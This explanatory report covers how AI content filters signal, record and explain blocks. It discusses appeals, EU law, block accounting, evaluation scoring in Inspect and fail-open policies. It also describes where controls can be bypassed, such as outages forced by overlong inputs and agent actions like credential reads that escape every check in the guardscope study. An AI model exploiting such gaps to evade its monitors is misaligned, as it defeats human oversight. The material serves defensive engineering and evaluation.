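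Biology and chemistry requests can have more lasting consequences. If OpenAI has high confidence that a user violated its policy, it blocks that user's identifier, and all the user's later GPT-5 requests fail with an "identifier blocked" error. As of June 2026, OpenAI could not unblock an individual identifier, so a microbiology student flagged by mistake might lose access permanently. The student's university could issue a new identifier, but OpenAI tells operators to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

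Identifiers work less well in automated pipelines. If the insurer uses one identifier for its whole summariser, a few alarming letters could stop the service for everyone. If it uses the claims handler's identifier, a customer's letter could count against an employee who didn't write it. An identifier for each customer would separate the cases, but a distressed customer could then look to the provider like a suspicious user.

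OpenAI's general appeals process leaves the company some discretion. *Transparency & content moderation* says OpenAI "may notify" users of enforcement and its reasons, and "may reassess" a decision after an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action. That promise of reversal is hard to reconcile with an identifier that OpenAI cannot unblock.

If the product has a thumbs-down button, a user can use it to report a single mistaken block. If the filter repeatedly blocks a harmless request, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request number and a short redacted description. A student using the university's chatbot would not normally see the request number. The university should give the student a reference number, look up the other details in its own log and send the appeal. It can do this only if it has kept the record.

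### Do explanations help users?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot replies. Each participant saw eight scenarios, half with a harmless motive and half with a malicious one. The reply was a full answer or one of four alternatives: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of related information, or a deliberately vague answer. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

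Bare refusals got the worst ratings. Giving a reason improved the ratings, especially for transparency, and worked slightly better than offering related information. Vague answers did best of the four responses, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as bare refusals did.

The vague answers gave no sign that the chatbot had withheld anything, so that result seems to give some support for hiding the intervention. But the participants were playing roles and did not have to act on the answers, so their ratings don't measure the harm of relying on weakened help. Participants also preferred full answers when their assigned motive was malicious, so high ratings do not show that a response was appropriate. A partial answer with a clear notice might keep much of the benefit, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

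Explanations may stop helping when refusals are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided 599 people into five groups. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw few or many, with or without explanations. Over 18 interactions, participants rated correct answers, deliberately false answers and any refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explanations increased satisfaction with refusals only when refusals were infrequent.

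Nor did refusing make the system's other answers more credible. Participants rated them no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused.

Those refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety. People may react more strongly to a safety notice, which can feel like an accusation. The effect of frequency probably still applies, because repeated interruptions are annoying whatever their cause. An operator whose filter often blocks harmless requests should therefore fix the filter before refining the message.

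Satisfaction is also different from what people do next, which older research on human moderation examined. In 2019, for example, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied Reddit users who had received explanations for removed posts. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises the evidence that explanations make users less likely to break the rules again. *3D4ALL* (2021), a paper on classifying 3D designs, cites research in which people saw removals as fairer when they were explained and were less likely to post again when they weren't.

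But most explanations on Reddit concern routine matters. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counted about 11.8 million explanations, of which bots sent 86% and only about 1.1% concerned harmful or illegal content. So the Reddit evidence is most relevant to blocks that an honest user can avoid by learning a rule, such as Anthropic's refusals of prompts that ask for a "reasoning" field. It is less relevant to false positives, where the user has broken no rule.

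### Who imposed the block?

AI providers' stop signals often fail to show whose rule the filter applied. The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, has codes for this. Companies, schools and internet providers often filter DNS to keep people away from dangerous or forbidden sites. Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, in *RFC 8914*, define codes that a DNS server can attach to its response. Five of them have close parallels in AI products:

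| Code | Meaning in DNS | Possible equivalent in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (15) | The server's operator has its own security policy against the site | The provider's usage policy |
| Censored (16) | An outside body requires the block | A law or court order |
| Filtered (17) | The client asked for this kind of filtering | A guardrail that the customer configured |
| Prohibited (18) | The server does not accept queries from this client | A suspended account, or a model the customer is not approved to use |
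| Forged Answer (4) | The server returns a false answer for policy reasons | A rewritten answer |

Each code suggests a different remedy. A customer can change its own guardrail, but has to ask the provider to correct a mistake in the provider's filter. Separate "blocked" and "prohibited" codes would remove the ambiguity in OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error. If Azure had used separate "blocked" and "filtered" codes, LaBossiere would have known whether a built-in filter or a configured one had acted.

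The right code depends on who receives it. If the insurer's own guardrail withholds a summary, the block is "filtered" for the insurer but "blocked" for the claims handler, so a program between them would need to translate the code. RFC 8914 allows a DNS server that forwards a response to drop the code or create a new one, which it recommends should name the original source. Dropping the code leaves the user with the same problem as an AI gateway that turns every finish reason into "stop".

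A DNS code can also be forged unless the connection is secure, so the standard forbids software from changing how it processes DNS in response to one. AI agents face a similar risk when they read web pages, which could contain text that imitates a halt message. The agent's code should accept a halt message only from the field that the filter or provider uses for it.

The DNS codes do not tell users whom to contact. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding the name of the organisation that filtered the request, a contact, a justification and a more specific code. The proposal was awaiting publication as a standard in August 2026. It argues that users who aren't told why a request was blocked may switch to an unfiltered service and lose the filter's protection against malware. Users of an AI product might similarly move to a model with weaker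 safeguards.

Adapted to the insurer, a notice for the claims handler could look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "blocked",
  "imposed_by": "Example Insurance",
  "category": "self_harm",
  "message": "A filter withheld this summary. Please read the letter.",
  "contact": "AI support desk",
  "record_id": "L-1187"
}
```

The score, threshold and filter version stay in the log, where the support desk can find them with the record number.

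### Does EU law require a reason?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) offers a fuller model for a notice. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. As Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets out, a provider must give affected users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts their content or suspends their accounts because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to challenge the decision.

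A DNS code uses a few bytes to indicate to a program what kind of rule applied. An Article 17 statement takes more work to produce, but it gives a person enough information to dispute the decision, so it suits a blocked account much better than a bare "identifier blocked" error.

The article probably does not cover a chatbot's blocked answer, because the answer comes from the model, not the user. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that model outputs fall outside the definition of hosting. They argue that the definition covers users' prompts, which ChatGPT stores to continue conversations, and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Verfassungsblog (2026) is more sceptical that generative AI fits a law designed for services that carry other people's information.

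If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, Article 17 would apply roughly as follows:

| Intervention | Does the user have a right to a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a user's custom GPT from its public catalogue | Probably, since the user provided its instructions and files |
| OpenAI suspends an account because of the user's prompts | Arguably, since the user provided the prompts |
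| A filter blocks a prompt | Unclear, since the prompt may stay visible in the user's history |
| A filter blocks the model's answer | Probably not |

OpenAI's own list of enforcement actions similarly includes account restrictions, limits on sharing, hidden GPTs and removed forum posts, but not blocked answers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT as well as GPTs and the forum, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions", which does not establish a right to challenge every block.

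Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot in that category. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the resulting duties start in January 2027 and include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. Those duties could expose systematic mistakes in a filter, but they do not give a user the reason a particular answer was blocked.

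## How can an operator find blocks that went unrecorded or unnoticed?

A system can send notices only about blocks that one of its programs has recorded. In the insurer's first system, the filter blocked the summary, but no later program received any sign of it. To find such cases, an operator has to count the items entering and leaving each stage and run tests with known correct results.

### Counting requests in and out

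Every request that a stage receives should end up in one of five groups:

received = delivered unchanged + altered + blocked + failed + pending

"Altered" includes masked text, rewritten text and fallback answers. "Failed" covers technical faults, and "pending" covers requests still waiting, for example for a reviewer. If the groups add up to less than the number received, some requests at that stage are unaccounted for. What one stage delivers, altered or not, should also match what the next stage receives.

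Suppose the insurer processes 10,000 letters in a week:

| Stage | Received | Unchanged | Altered | Blocked | Failed | Pending | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's input filter | 10,000 | 9,840 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider's model and filters | 9,940 | 9,800 | 20 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Insurer's output filter | 9,820 | 9,660 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The first two stages balance, so the fault lies at the output filter or in the code around it. The insurer can trace the 30 missing summaries by their request identifiers:

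1. A program lists the identifiers that reached the output filter and removes every one with a recorded outcome, which leaves 30.
2. It looks up these 30 in the filter's own trace and in the customer database.
3. For 21 of them, the trace shows a block. The connecting code caught the error and moved on to the next letter without recording an outcome.
4. Six were in the filter when the server restarted, so they belong under "failed".
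5. Three summaries are in the database, so the stage delivered them and only the log entry is missing.

The corrected counts for the output filter are 9,663 letters unchanged, 30 altered, 121 blocked and six failed. Although the original gap was only 0.3% of all letters, 21 of the filter's blocks (17%) were missing from the log, and staff now have those letters to read.

Totals can match even when records are missing. If the code had logged 30 other summaries twice, the table would have shown no gap. Retries often cause such duplicates, so each attempt needs its own number as well as the number of the original request. Anthropic warns that one conversation turn can produce several refusals, for example when an agent and its subagents are all refused.

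The count of requests received should come from a different program than the one that records outcomes, such as the web server in front of it. Otherwise, if the program crashes before it writes anything, the request will be missing from both counts and they will still match.

### Blocks recorded as ordinary results

The accounting rule misses an empty string that a program has counted as "delivered unchanged", as happened to the letter about the flooded kitchen. Vobbili, in *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, describes a similar loss that involved no filter. Vobbili ran a group of AI agents that reviewed security alerts and posted their verdicts in a team chat room. When the main model's server failed, the system switched to a backup model, which returned status 200 and an empty verdict for every alert. The next program treated an empty verdict as nothing to report.

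The bot posted nothing in the room for most of an hour while every dashboard looked healthy. Vobbili learned of the problem when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. Every alert had an outcome, so comparing the number of alerts with the number of outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Vobbili's system now raises an error when a verdict is empty or incomplete.

A program can also misclassify a block by reading the wrong field. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, a refused turn can carry the stop reason "end_turn", the same as a finished one. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check the type of both the stop reason and the stop details. Code written for the ordinary API, where checking the stop reason is enough, could count these refusals as answers.

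The insurer can look for blocks that these checks missed by reading a random sample of the summaries recorded as unchanged. If staff read 300 and find no disguised block, the true share is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. Up to about 97 of the 9,663 summaries could still be disguised blocks, so sampling works best for common faults.

### How refusals distort test scores

Unnoticed blocks also affect measurements of what a model can do. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, treats a filter's refusal as an ordinary model output by default. The agent may try again if the evaluator allows retries. Otherwise the agent stops and Inspect scores the task. The institute warns that the score is typically zero, which looks the same as a real failure.

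Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A filter blocks ten of them, and the model solves 72 of the other 90. With fallback turned on, a second model solves six of the ten blocked tasks. The evaluator could report any of these scores:

| Method | Calculation | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 72 / 100 | 72% | The model behind its filter, without a fallback |
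| Exclude refusals | 72 / 90 | 80% | The model on the tasks its filter allows |
| Include fallback answers | 78 / 100 | 78% | The two models together |

None of these is the model's own score on all 100 tasks. Without the filter, it might have solved anywhere from none to all ten of the blocked tasks, so that score lies between 72% and 82%.

How an evaluator counts refusals can change a ranking. Suppose a rival model with no filter solves 75 of the 100 tasks. The first model ranks second if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, and first if the evaluator excludes them or includes the fallback answers. But a fair comparison that excludes refusals must leave out the same ten tasks for both models. If the rival solved only two of those ten, it solved 73 of the other 90, or 81%, and ranks slightly ahead.

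In tests of dangerous abilities, counting refusals as failures can make a model look safer than it is. A model that scores zero on a hacking task because of its filter may still have the skill, and someone who got past the filter could use it. To measure that skill, an evaluator needs a version of the model without the filter. For a customer who will always use the model behind its filter, the 72% figure may be more useful.

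### Making refusals visible in Inspect

Since September 2026, evaluators have been able to set Inspect to fail on refusals. A refusal then ends the sample, Inspect's term for one run of a task, with an error that lists the model, its role in the test and the refusal category. By default, the first such error stops the whole evaluation, so evaluators who want to collect all the refusals also have to let Inspect continue after errors. The refusal setting can apply to the model under test but not to the model that grades its answers.

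The error does not always reach Inspect. When an evaluator tests an agent built with another toolkit by running it in the same process as Inspect, the error passes through the agent's own code first. UK AISI warns that a broad exception handler there will catch the error and stop it from reaching Inspect. The sample may then still get a zero, even though the evaluator has turned the setting on. If the agent runs in a separate sandbox, the sample fails however the agent handles the error.

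Inspect also counts refusals, and the evaluator can compare that count with the number of failed samples. The two can differ for harmless reasons. If three retries are allowed, for example, a sample fails only after four refusals in a row. But if an evaluation has 40 refusals, no retries and no failed samples, an exception handler is probably hiding the refusals.

Scores can also change when Inspect does. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several relevant updates:

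- Until August, Inspect could store a refusal in its cache, so a retry might replay the old refusal without asking the model again.
- Since late September, several standard scorers have labelled empty answers "no_response". The label separates them from wrong answers, but the score is the same.
- Since October, a block under OpenAI's biological-risk policy has counted as a filter stop. Before that, it made the sample fail.

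The October change makes providers' blocks more consistent, but it can lower the score of an unchanged model. Failed samples that an evaluator used to leave out may now count as zeros. Published results should therefore state the version of Inspect as well as the number of refusals.

Inspect also counts the fallbacks in each sample, including later turns that went straight to the second model, so an evaluator can set aside every sample that used the second model.

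According to UK AISI's page on fallbacks, Anthropic's API does not report the refusal category when a second model answers. That page seems to be out of date, because Anthropic's current guide includes the category in the fallback block, though it may be null. In Anthropic's guide from June 2026, the block named the two models but gave no reason. That month, Willison (2026) quoted an Anthropic announcement that fallback responses would include reasons within days.

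Anthropic's page is therefore the current one on this point, although UK AISI has since updated other parts of its page. An evaluator who needs the categories can look for them in the raw API responses. Inspect also needs the category to determine whether Anthropic charged for a refusal that came before any output. Because the category is missing, Inspect leaves any such charge out of its cost estimate when a fallback answers, so the real bill can exceed the evaluator's spending limit.

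### When the filter gives no verdict

When a filter crashes or runs out of time, the system can fail open and deliver unchecked text, or fail closed and withhold text that is probably harmless.

Suppose a filter is down while 1,000 requests arrive, and ten of them would break the policy. Failing open lets those ten through, while failing closed stops 990 harmless requests. Failing closed is better if letting one violation through does more than 99 times as much harm as stopping one harmless request. That is unlikely for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but quite possible for an agent that can delete customer records.

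The calculation assumes that outages happen by chance. If someone can cause them, for example by sending texts so long that the filter times out, that person can bypass the filter in a system that fails open. The share of harmful requests during an outage could then be much higher than usual.

Providers handle filter failures differently depending on the risk. Microsoft's Azure service fails open, and the only warning is an error in the filter's results. For agents that do authorised security testing, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Such an agent could attack the wrong computer, which is harder to fix than a delay.

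Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends that developers' laptops and production systems needing only best-effort protection fail open, and that strict production systems fail closed. For regulated systems shared by several customers, it adds a second setting that stops the agent whenever any part of the filtering system has a fault, even a brief restart. Because a small fault then stops all work, the operator needs an alarm that calls someone immediately.

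Whichever policy an operator chooses, "not checked" has to be a state of its own, separate from whether the text was delivered:

| What happened | Check | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The filter passed the text | Completed | Delivered |
| The filter blocked the text | Completed | Withheld |
| The filter was down and the system failed open | Not checked | Delivered |
| The filter was down and the system failed closed | Not checked | Withheld |

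In the accounting rule, the third case belongs under "unchanged" and the fourth under "failed", but the operator should also count each separately. Suppose a filter is down for half of the day's 10,000 requests and blocks 100 of the other 5,000, or 2% of the requests it checked. If the operator divides by all 10,000, the block rate appears to fall to 1%, as if users had started sending safer requests. If the system failed closed and counted the 5,000 unchecked requests as blocks, the rate would appear to jump to 51%.

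Once the filter is running again, the separate state also lets the operator check the texts that got through and withdraw any that break the policy. A user whose request was blocked because the filter was unavailable can learn the reason, and won't waste time rewording a harmless question.

Some products already distinguish text that passed the rules from text that the rules never checked. In one of the security company Arcjet's functions, the decision can be "ALLOW" in both cases. Arcjet's *How do I secure an OpenAI Agents SDK agent?* tells developers to check a separate flag that shows whether the decision failed open. If a program stores only "ALLOW", its records won't show whether the rules ran.

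An operator can't find missed blocks from a record of denials. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to have Claude hold each prompt until their own security server allows or denies it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), customers can configure what happens if this check fails, and Anthropic records every denial. If a customer chose to let prompts through during a failure, the list of denials would be short on a day when the security server was down, because prompts would be getting through unchecked.

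The warning may also be in an unexpected place. On Microsoft's community site, a developer described a custom list of banned Chinese terms that blocked a prompt but not an answer. The response containing that answer had the finish reason "stop" and an error with the message "The contents are not filtered". But the error was in "content_filter_result", while the documented field, "content_filter_results", was empty, so a program that checked only the documented field would have missed the error.

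### Testing with harmless blocks and planned outages

An operator can test the signal's whole route by sending an input that is certain to trigger the filter and then checking every place where the block should appear. For the insurer, it should appear in the status the second program receives, the "not assessed" value in the database, the queue for trained staff and the audit log.

The test input should be harmless, because real violations could lead a provider to restrict the account. In 2025, Anthropic published a string of characters that made its API return a refusal. Anthropic's current guide no longer lists the string, so developers should not rely on it for newer models. An operator with its own filter can ban a made-up word and test with it. To test the output filter, the operator can replace the model's answer with prepared text containing the word, since the model might leave it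 out.

Planned outages test what happens when there is no verdict. These tests would cover the main faults described so far:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Send the banned word in a prompt, an answer and a tool call | Three blocks, each with the right stage and a log entry |
| Stop the filter | "Not checked", with delivery according to the chosen policy |
| Delay the filter beyond its time limit | The same as when it stops |
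| Make the filter return an unknown word in place of a verdict | "Not checked", never "passed" |
| Replace the main model's answer with an empty one | An error or an alert, never "no concerns" |
| Block one branch of a task with several branches | A final report that names the missing part |

The operator should run the outage tests on a separate copy of the system first, because a mistake could let unfiltered text reach customers. Test blocks can run regularly on the live system if each is labelled so that it stays out of the statistics. Vobbili now sends an artificial alert through the whole system on a schedule, and gets an urgent message if no verdict appears within a few minutes. The scheduled alert would also catch a fault that disappears by itself. Vobbili's original fault ended as soon as the main model's server came back, so without a test it could have recurred unnoticed.

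A test block shows only that the route it took works. If an agent can write a file through a tool or a shell command, the operator has to test both.

### Actions that no filter checks

The accounting rule also misses any action that never passes through a filter, because no stage counts it as received. To find such actions, the guardscope tool compares the filters' records with what the operating system's kernel observed. Toyoda and colleagues first analyzed 15 action paths on paper, then used guardscope to test real agents and controls in eight arrangements, from no control to one in the kernel.

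Each run had these steps:

1. The testing program set up the agent and the control.
2. It tried an action that the policy had to deny. The run continued only if the control refused the action and its record of the refusal arrived.
3. It replayed 15 fixed actions, including tool calls, file writes and network connections. No language model took part, so every run contained the same actions.
4. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel.
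5. The program compared the two sets of records and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy stopped it, such as a network block.

The second step is a test block like the one described above. Without it, a control that was still starting would look like one with poor coverage. The comparison in the last step also covers denials, so guardscope would report a discrepancy if a control reported denying an action but the kernel sensor detected that the action took place.

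One arrangement, which combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway in front of its tools, checked all seven tool calls. In every run, the other eight actions, including starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any policy check. The arrangement's records would have looked complete because they contained a decision for every tool call.

ActPlane, a product that places a control in the kernel, had almost the opposite gaps. It checked seven of the 15 actions and denied one of them, but missed all seven tool calls and one network message. According to the paper analysis, a control in that position could check 13 of the 15 paths. ActPlane checked fewer because it monitors only some of the kernel's operations. Together, the two arrangements checked 14 of the 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues tested them separately.

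Blocking an exit can be simpler than checking it. In another setup, a rule that blocked direct network access prevented both direct network actions, and the kernel sensor confirmed this. An agent that only summarises letters needs few exits, so the insurer could block most of them and check the rest.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other 11 are still based on the analysis. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, which may have been wrong. The study therefore can't show how many harmful actions these controls would stop. Its results also may not hold on another computer. ActPlane failed to load on two of the kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so an operator should repeat the test block after every system update.
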